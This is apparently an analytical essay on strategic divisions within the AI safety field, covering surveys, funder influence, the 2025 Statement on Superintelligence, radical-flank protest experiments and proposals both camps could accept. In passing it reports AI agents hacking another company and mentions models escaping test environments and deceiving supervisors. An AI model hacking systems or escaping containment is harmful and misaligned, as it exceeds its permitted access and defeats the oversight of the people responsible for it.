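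When asked about the field's mistakes, some interviewees said it had helped start a race by supporting the leading companies, while others said it had called for an unhelpful pause. So the division already existed in the first year after ChatGPT. David Krueger, an AI researcher who was interviewed, thought the underlying problem was that humanity is very bad at global coordination, and pointed to decades of inaction on climate change. He still went on to testify at the Canadian hearings.

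The interviewer chose people partly for variety and partly because they were easy to reach, so the group has no meaningful response rate. Many interviewees criticised MIRI, but nobody from MIRI took part because the staff the interviewer asked were unavailable. Not every interview covered every subject, so the eight people not counted on either side about a takeover may not have discussed it.

Other evidence has different gaps. Katja Grace's surveys covered far more people, and the median answer was a 5–10% chance of AI destroying humanity, but she asked machine learning researchers in general, not safety researchers specifically. The forum polls that favoured a pause had 30 and 39 voters, all self-selected. The July 2026 petition has 1,386 signatures from company employees, but nobody knows how many of their colleagues read it and declined to sign.

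A low response rate can distort even a large survey. If 30% of researchers want a halt and they are twice as likely as the others to reply, 46% of the replies will favour a halt. A survey could also undercount people who want a halt, if they are afraid that their employer will see their answers. A useful survey would be anonymous, draw names at random from a list that includes MIRI and the companies, and ask separately about a unilateral pause and an international one.

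### How funders can shape opinion

Funders can make a strategy look respectable without persuading anyone. Suppose 100 people finish their training, evenly divided between the two strategies, and employers offer 20 jobs in safety research and two in campaigning. The other 78 find work elsewhere. Five years later, the 22 professionals are the ones who speak at conferences and advise funders, and 20 of them favour safety research, even though nobody has lied or changed their mind.

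The field's history fits this pattern. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a study of events in the field, finds that work on foundations and strategy fell from 67% of events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, while technical safety rose to about 60%. Anthropic has more connections than any other organisation in the study. But the shift also has an innocent explanation, since researchers in 2010 had no advanced AI to experiment on and so wrote more about philosophy.

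Critics also point to personal and financial ties between Open Philanthropy and Anthropic. Besides the family connection, Justen notes that Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Open Philanthropy's AI governance grantmaking, sat on Anthropic's board until 2024. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, hold an Anthropic stake now worth more than $500 million, which they reportedly moved to a separate nonprofit vehicle in early 2025.

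Future donations will depend even more on AI companies. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, projected that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Stan concludes that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on their share prices. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz both hold much of their wealth in AI, and asks how likely the leading companies are to lose 80% of their value within two years.

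A successful treaty might cause that kind of fall. A foundation with $1 billion in AI shares would lose $800 million, just when safety researchers had time to use the money. One commenter on Chen's questions thought this might not matter, because funding would be worth less after a crash. That could be true if AI progress had stalled by itself, but after a treaty like the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the world would be relying on years of well-funded alignment research, and governments would probably have to pay for it.

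Still, owning AI shares doesn't seem to determine which strategy a donor backs. Tallinn and Moskovitz were both early investors in Anthropic, yet Tallinn's fund supports speed limits on AI, and Moskovitz's $10 million went to an organisation that wants to shut down the work Anthropic does.

Some critics accuse the same network of the opposite bias. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) alleges that effective altruists used political committees, philanthropies and nonprofits in a planned effort to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. Coefficient made 226 AI safety grants in 2025, enough for critics on either side to find many examples.

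None of this rules out the simplest explanation, that funders looked at both strategies and thought safety research was more promising. One way to test this is to see how funders respond to new evidence. In 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked another company, over a thousand employees of AI companies asked for tools to slow down, and the heads of the leading companies said they agreed. A funder that had avoided campaigns because it thought nobody would listen should now be moving some money towards them, or be able to explain why not.

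Surveys could also compare what grantees say anonymously with what they say under their own names. If 60% privately wanted a halt but only 20% would say so in public, fear of losing a grant or a job would be a likely reason. Surveys could also compare grantees with professors who have permanent posts and no safety grants. If the two groups divide between the strategies in the same way, funders probably don't have much influence on opinion.

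### Would the next dollar do more good?

Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, calls grassroots campaigning arguably the most underfunded area in AI safety. Vael Gates founded a campaign group, and so knows the work well but is also obviously sympathetic to it. Gates adds that groups used to having no money become timid and miss chances to act. Dickens, in *AI safety landscape and strategic gaps*, reached a similar conclusion about policy advocacy and communication after looking at 77 organisations for the research group Rethink Priorities.

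The argument from neglect relies on diminishing returns. If returns follow the square root of the number of people, as in the earlier example, then with 600 researchers and 45 campaigners, the next campaigner raises the odds of a halt 3.7 times as much as the next researcher raises the odds of surviving a race. That is about twice the 1.8 times needed to make campaigning the better choice, so campaigning is better unless a campaign achieves less than about half as much as a research effort of the same size.

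That last condition is the weak point, because you can't tell from a small budget whether it holds. Perpetual motion machines get almost no funding, yet even the first million dollars spent on them would achieve nothing. A field may be small because funders overlooked it, because they looked at it carefully and decided it wouldn't work, or because there are too few good people to hire.

In ControlAI's appeal, Miotti and colleagues estimate that $50 million a year would give them about a 10% chance of achieving an international ban on superintelligence, and $500 million about 30%. On these figures, each million dollars of the first $50 million adds 0.2 percentage points on average, and each million after that adds less than a quarter as much.

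ControlAI admits that the estimates in *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* are mostly gut feeling. In the discussion of the post, one reader objected to putting such a guess in the title, and ControlAI then changed the title. The reader would have found the claim more credible if ControlAI could show that it had accurately forecast the costs and results of its past programmes.

A bigger difficulty is that 10% is the total chance of a ban, and a donor needs to know how much the money adds to it. If the chance would be 8% without ControlAI's expansion, $50 million a year buys two percentage points instead of ten. The AI Futures Project gives its own proposed slowdown, or something like it, a 5–20% chance without assuming that anyone will give ControlAI $50 million.

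Miotti and colleagues also expect to need much less money than other American campaigns. About $400 million went into the fight over abortion in 2024 because each side had to outspend the other, but they think extinction is different, since almost nobody wants it. However, people who don't want extinction can still oppose a ban if they don't believe in the danger. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes AI regulation, started with more than $100 million from investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Hashim and Irwin report that the committee received no new donations last quarter and faces voters who want regulation, so ControlAI may still be right about the public.

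What a group would do with more money is better evidence of its need than the size of its budget. In its December 2025 appeal, MIRI (2025) said it didn't know whether it would hire one or two communications staff or many more, partly because it was short of money. Extra money could clearly have made a difference then. MIRI raised $3.4 million of the $6 million it wanted, and in early 2026 it received $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and the $10 million from Moskovitz. That roughly tripled its reserves, so by that summer it was no longer starved of money.

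ControlAI says it would use $50 million to hire about 18 people to brief members of Congress. Roughly one person had previously met 18 members in five months. This is a plausible use of the money, although much more than briefings would be needed to get a treaty. ControlAI isn't set up to accept gifts below $100,000, so it couldn't take Ruth's monthly donation. PauseAI's British branch could use her £1,000 a month immediately, and it would cover about an eighth of the branch's costs.

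## Does naming two sides help or harm cooperation?

Ruth can donate to PauseAI without her employer finding out, but if she signs a public statement, all her colleagues can see her name. Max Tegmark wanted the 2025 superintelligence statement to make people's positions visible. The heads of the leading companies had signed the 2023 extinction statement alongside people who wanted to stop them, and a statement that proposed a remedy would separate the two groups. Some people who share his fears think dividing the field like this makes it harder to work together.

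### The superintelligence statement

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". It says the prohibition should not be lifted until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence will be built "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in".

The institute launched the statement on 22 October 2025, the day Bloomberg published *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). More than 15,000 people had signed by that evening, and over 50,000 within weeks, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 that the campaign group Ekō had collected.

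The first signatories agree on little else. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates, evangelical leaders, Prince Harry and a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Steve Bannon signed, as did Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Zvi Mowshowitz announced in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that he had signed too.

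The institute published an American poll with the statement. In the poll, 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported unregulated development. Tegmark's conclusion that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence" goes too far. The 64% is the better figure, because the 95% counts everyone who did not support unregulated development, including anyone who dislikes the lack of rules, or has no opinion about them, without having thought about superintelligence.

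Tegmark left the statement's wording loose on purpose. He thinks lawyers and experts can settle the details once there is enough political will, and notes that people agreed to ban child pornography before legislators worked out exactly what the term covered. As a result, the signatories interpret the statement differently. Stuart Russell, an AI pioneer who signed it, calls it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

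### Reasons for not signing

Russell's comment somewhat supports the objection by Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, that the statement is too vague to turn into good law. In the discussion of *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, Barak pointed out that nobody agrees on a definition of superintelligence. It is even less clear what would count as developing superintelligence rather than AI in general. A company that trains a model to write better code, for instance, may be doing both.

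Barak also objected that a prohibition would drive development into secrecy. This is a real danger with a badly enforced ban, which is why detailed plans for a halt put so much effort into tracing chips. But companies already keep their most capable models to themselves, so development isn't open without a ban either.

Another commenter replied that the statement doesn't mention laws. Biologists agreed to a moratorium on some genetic research in 1975 without a law requiring it, and email providers adopted voluntary standards against abuse. Space agencies follow shared guidelines to avoid contaminating other planets, and many newspapers don't name victims of sexual assault. The commenter admitted that consensus and moral pressure might not be enough for AI. They probably wouldn't be, since none of those groups had to give up a product that investors value at hundreds of billions of dollars.

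The commenter who objected to requiring public support was sceptical of deciding important questions by popular vote after decades of living in California, and also mentioned Brexit. They thought the world would be much worse off if people had only ever done what was popular, and gave cars and unleaded petrol as examples. Someone replied that the public could have a say without a referendum, and that people might have good reasons not to want superintelligence even if it were safe. The objector accepted the first point but still thought a vote was the most likely way to measure public support.

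The examples are also less relevant than they look. A government that introduces unleaded petrol against the public's wishes can reverse the decision the following year. It couldn't reverse the introduction of superintelligence, which is a good reason to ask people first.

Nobody could guarantee that signing would never harm an employee's career. Tegmark's solution was to let employees promise to sign if enough colleagues did, but these promises can fail even when many people are willing. Suppose five people at a company would sign if five colleagues did, and another five would sign if ten did. Nobody signs, because each of the second five has only nine colleagues to count on, and without them each of the first five has only four. If an eleventh person would also sign with ten others, all eleven can sign together. So a short list of signatures from a company is little evidence of how many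 of its staff agree. Many employees signed "Pacing the Frontier" in 2026, but that petition's demands were much weaker, so their signatures don't show that the fear of career harm had gone.

The campaign may have put some people off. The day after signing, one signatory received an email with the slogan "Let's take our future back from Big Tech" and thought it might alienate undecided people who work at large technology companies. Those people's signatures would have been the most informative.

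### Alliances built on an ambiguous word

One commenter welcomed the statement because it helped dissolve a "conflationary alliance", an alliance that exists only because its members use the same word for different things. The term "AI safety" covers people who want to prevent superintelligence, at least for now, and people who want to build it carefully. The commenter expected the second plan to kill everyone and thought it necessary to say so clearly. They didn't consider people immoral just for supporting that plan, but they argued that the habits that make a discussion pleasant don't always keep your family alive.

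The ambiguity hurts the smaller group more. If a donor who wants a halt gives $1,000 to a fund that splits its money in proportion to the AI safety field's staff, only around $40 would go to campaigns for a halt, because about 45 of the field's 1,100 people are campaigners. A politician who hears that a company employs many AI safety experts could assume that they approve of what it is building.

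But ambiguous alliances can be useful. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* (2023) was meant to make it easier for people to voice concern about the most severe risks. It could hardly have done this so well without the signatures of AI company heads, who wouldn't have signed a call for a halt.

The 2025 statement also created an ambiguous alliance. The actor Stephen Fry signed it because he sees "simply no need" for superintelligence, which he thinks people could never understand or control. Bengio signed it too, but he writes about what scientists must do "to safely advance toward superintelligence". If researchers met the safety condition, he and Fry might well be on opposite sides.

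This matters less than it seems, because for now Fry and Bengio want the same thing. An ambiguous word does most harm when the people using it disagree about what to do next. So "AI safety" is a bad label for advice to governments, because the people it covers want governments to do incompatible things, but it works well for research on whether models deceive their supervisors, which both groups want done.

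The demand for a slowdown has also spread to organisations that once avoided it. The Center for AI Safety, whose one-sentence statement in 2023 proposed no remedy, has agreed to deliver another statement to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. Signatories of the new statement call for "a global slowdown through international agreements", according to *#TeamHuman* by Team Human, a campaign led by popular video creators. So people have named a remedy and still built large coalitions, at least outside the field.

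### Asking people to choose a side

Most of the complaints about Tegmark's post concerned its title. Raemon, who helps run LessWrong, thought the distinction was real and that people should keep track of it. But he worried that asking people which side they were on would make the two groups more real. He thought it was sometimes right to encourage factions, but considered it bad form on LessWrong, particularly if whoever does it doesn't acknowledge the downside. He would have preferred a post about a specific belief.

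*Plan 1 and Plan 2* predicts that forcing sincere safety researchers to choose a side may lead them to choose their more competitive colleagues over the pessimists who criticise them, even though they agree with the pessimists that a halt would be good. Ruth, for example, would be glad to see a treaty, but she may stop saying so if "the other side" seems to include everyone at her company.

Another commenter feared that people who feel insulted will defend their positions instead of quietly changing their minds. The commenter also argued that cautious people have an advantage in a discussion, because the case for caution is strong, but would lose a fight, because they are a minority.

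TsviBT, who had called the combined position fake, replied that people must first stop pretending that support for racing is "just a view". He compared it to some statisticians' denial that smoking causes cancer, which it would be misleading to call a nuanced opinion. That is a good reason to be suspicious of some company executives, but not of every alignment researcher, and it doesn't answer the argument about who would win. Who would win may depend on where the fight takes place. Supporters of a halt are outnumbered inside AI companies, but judging by the 64% in the poll, they could win in front of the public.

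*Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety*, a 2026 post, distinguishes conflict, in which people may still look for a deal, from enmity, in which they usually don't. Its main example is a public message in which Eliezer Yudkowsky told Pete Hegseth, the American secretary of war, that the heads of AI companies would "discard you like used toilet paper" if they could. If officials and developers each expect the other to destroy them, they are less likely to look for an agreement. In every version of the mathematical model of an AI race described earlier, more enmity between the teams also makes a disaster more likely.

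Several people disagreed. One argued that if another group already treats you as an enemy, a warning may protect you. Another pointed out that some plans for governing AI assume that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei can work together, and said those plans will fail if everyone is too polite to mention how badly the two get on. A third said that people who insist on building something likely to destroy humanity are enemies, and that no compromise with them is possible.

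The most useful reply suggested telling people that they are doing something bad without telling them that they are bad people. Someone who accepts the role of villain has less reason to stop, and others may give up trying to persuade them. The same distinction helps with the original dispute, because people can say whether they agree with a proposal without saying who their friends are. A PauseAI member in the discussion imagined an Anthropic employee who signs the statement but doesn't want to join either camp, and said they strongly wanted to cooperate with such a person. That employee could sign Tegmark's statement, but the title of his post leaves no room for people outside both camps.

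### The climate comparison

People on both sides of this question cite climate change. One commenter said that after it became a party issue in the United States, Americans became more doubtful of human-caused warming even as the evidence grew. Another objected to explaining an international problem entirely through American politics, and replied that most countries have cross-party agreement on the climate and that the division has hardly affected what governments achieve.

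A third thought that political division over climate change had done little harm because the problem turned out to be easier to solve than people had feared, without much government intervention. Alignment might turn out to be easy too. But if it needs a lot of government support, division could do far more damage than it did to climate policy.

The objection about American politics is fair for climate policy but weaker for AI. Other countries can build wind farms whatever Congress does, but they can't make OpenAI slow down. A formal treaty also needs a two-thirds vote in the US Senate, or 67 senators if all of them vote, and neither party is likely to have that many. A halt that only one party supported would therefore be hard to achieve.

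However, Tegmark divided a profession rather than the electorate. His institute has worked hard to avoid a party division, as the signatures of Bannon and Rice show. It also joined trade unions, Christian groups, ControlAI and PauseAI in endorsing *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The climate comparison is a good warning against letting one party adopt the cause, but it is little help in understanding a quarrel among experts, because climate scientists mostly agreed.

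### Do radicals help moderates?

AI safety advocates have worked mostly behind the scenes for years, but some activists now want them to seek mass support, as the climate movement did (Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes the debate). Researchers who study social movements call a movement's most radical part its radical flank. A radical flank could make moderates look reasonable by comparison, or it could discredit everyone in the movement.

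Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 people. In one, each person first read about an animal campaign group. The researchers varied the group's demands, such as better farm conditions or an end to all use of animals, and its tactics, such as peaceful marches or pouring blood over meat lorries. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group and said how much they supported it. The other experiment did the same with climate groups.

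In one experiment, people supported moderates slightly more after reading about radical tactics, but later experiments had mixed results. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024) gave people fictional newspaper articles in which a peaceful group appeared beside either a violent group or another peaceful one. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports a much larger experiment in France, and *They're going too far* reports one in Austria.

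| Experiment | People | Effect of radical tactics on support for moderates |
|---|---|---|
| Animal rights (Simpson and colleagues) | 1,116 | Up from 5.01 to 5.25 out of 7 (0.14 standard deviations) |
| Climate (Simpson and colleagues) | 1,656 | Up from 69.3 to 73.2 out of 100 (0.14) |
| British university food (Dasch and colleagues) | 485 | Up from 3.36 to 4.12 out of 7 (0.50) |
| American fracking (Dasch and colleagues) | 455 | Up from 3.56 to 3.83 out of 7 (0.16, possibly chance) |
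| French climate protests | 8,001 | No evidence of a gain |
| Austrian climate protests | 1,407 | A gain only if the moderates distanced themselves from the radicals |

An effect of 0.14 standard deviations is small. It would move someone from the middle of a group of 100 up about six places, while an effect of 0.50 would move them up 19. Simpson and colleagues warn that their method may favour a positive result, because participants read about the two groups in quick succession and so probably compared them more than they would in ordinary life.

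The radicals themselves usually lose support, but studies differ somewhat on whether their cause does too. In France, extreme protests reduced support for climate policies such as a carbon tax, and more extreme protests reduced it further. Simpson and colleagues found no such harm. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports two smaller studies, in Australia and Britain, that also found none. A review of the research, which the University of Hamburg's *Study of the month* summarises, found both helpful and harmful effects and concluded that violence makes harm more likely.

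This is difficult to apply to AI, mainly because the two strategies differ in what people demand rather than in how they protest. In the experiments by Simpson and colleagues, a radical demand made no reliable difference to support for the moderates, so there is little reason to expect that peaceful calls for a halt will make milder regulation more popular. The radical demand did reduce support for the group that made it, from 4.46 to 2.53 out of 7 in the animal rights experiment. Campaigners for a halt may not lose as much support, because ending all use of animals is probably a much less popular demand than delaying superintelligence.

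Tactics could still become important. OpenAI once locked down its San Francisco offices over an activist's alleged threat. Stop AI, to which the activist reportedly belonged, and PauseAI both condemned violence. The Austrian experiment suggests that condemning it was good strategy as well as right. But the moderates in that experiment gained by rejecting the radicals' actions, such as vandalism, so the result gives a company researcher no reason to expect the same benefit from denouncing the idea of a halt.

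The experiments also measured what members of the public thought minutes after reading a short description. Real news coverage is often less neutral than those descriptions. German newspapers, for example, covered the road-blocking climate group Last Generation mainly as a story about extremism and crime. The cooperation at issue here is mostly between researchers, company leaders and officials, who know one another and have jobs at stake, and no experiment has tested how they react.

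### Work that both sides could accept

People who can't agree on a strategy can still build things that both strategies need. Technology for checking what a data centre is doing is probably the best example. Campaigners need it to enforce a treaty. Companies in a race could use it to check that a rival has really joined a two-month pause, which would make pausing first less risky.

Both sides are already asking for something like this. The company employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" wanted governments to develop tools for a slowdown. In his September 2026 *Statement* for the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) welcomed calls at the United Nations for pacing and coordination but said the situation required practical solutions. The two sides would still disagree about when to use the tools, but they could put off that argument until the tools exist. However, someone who thinks a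 halt would be worse than a race has a reason not to help develop them.

Transparency rules should appeal to Barak, who opposed a prohibition because he considers transparency essential. A law might require a company to tell regulators within 30 days when an internal model far exceeds its public ones, and to report any model's escape from a test environment. Campaigners would learn how close the danger was, and safety researchers elsewhere would learn what to study. The main risk is that publishing technical details would help rivals catch up, so regulators might have to keep some details confidential.

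Stronger protection for employees who speak up would help both sides too. One supporter of the statement argued that the law should protect what employees say privately about their company's goals, as well as formal whistleblowing. Staff at AI companies don't know how many colleagues share their doubts, and this supporter thinks that is partly why most of those who have spoken out are former employees. An anonymous staff survey run by an outside organisation would be a cheap way to find out without asking anyone to pick a side.

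*Plan 1 and Plan 2* proposes "model syncing", in which two people who disagree spend several hours trying to understand each other's picture of the world. They look for cruxes, the questions their disagreement depends on, without trying to persuade each other. Its author, a pessimist about alignment who was moving from technical research to working for a halt, offered to do this with well-regarded researchers on the other side.

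For example, suppose a pessimist gives a race a 5% chance of ending well and an optimist gives it 29%. They discover that they agree the chance is 2% if AI improves very suddenly and 32% if it improves gradually. Their whole difference comes from how likely they think a sudden jump is, which the pessimist puts at 90% and the optimist at 10%. They can stop arguing about whether companies are trustworthy and discuss what they would expect to see over the next six months if a jump were coming.

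Real disagreements rarely divide neatly into two sides. One commenter listed the doubts people still have after hearing the whole argument that alignment is hard. Some were about a halt, such as whether a long pause would become unstable and whether governments will agree to one before they see a frightening demonstration. Pessimists and optimists could study both questions together. Other doubts are more about values, such as whether AI systems that replaced humanity might be worthwhile successors.

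The commenter who once wanted to "build it before someone evil" said they would have ignored anyone who told them failure was certain or who didn't seem to understand how neural networks work. They thought they might have changed their mind sooner if someone had asked exactly how they planned to align the system, then worked through the answer with them. Pessimists could try this with a colleague at an AI company without first deciding which side either of them is on.
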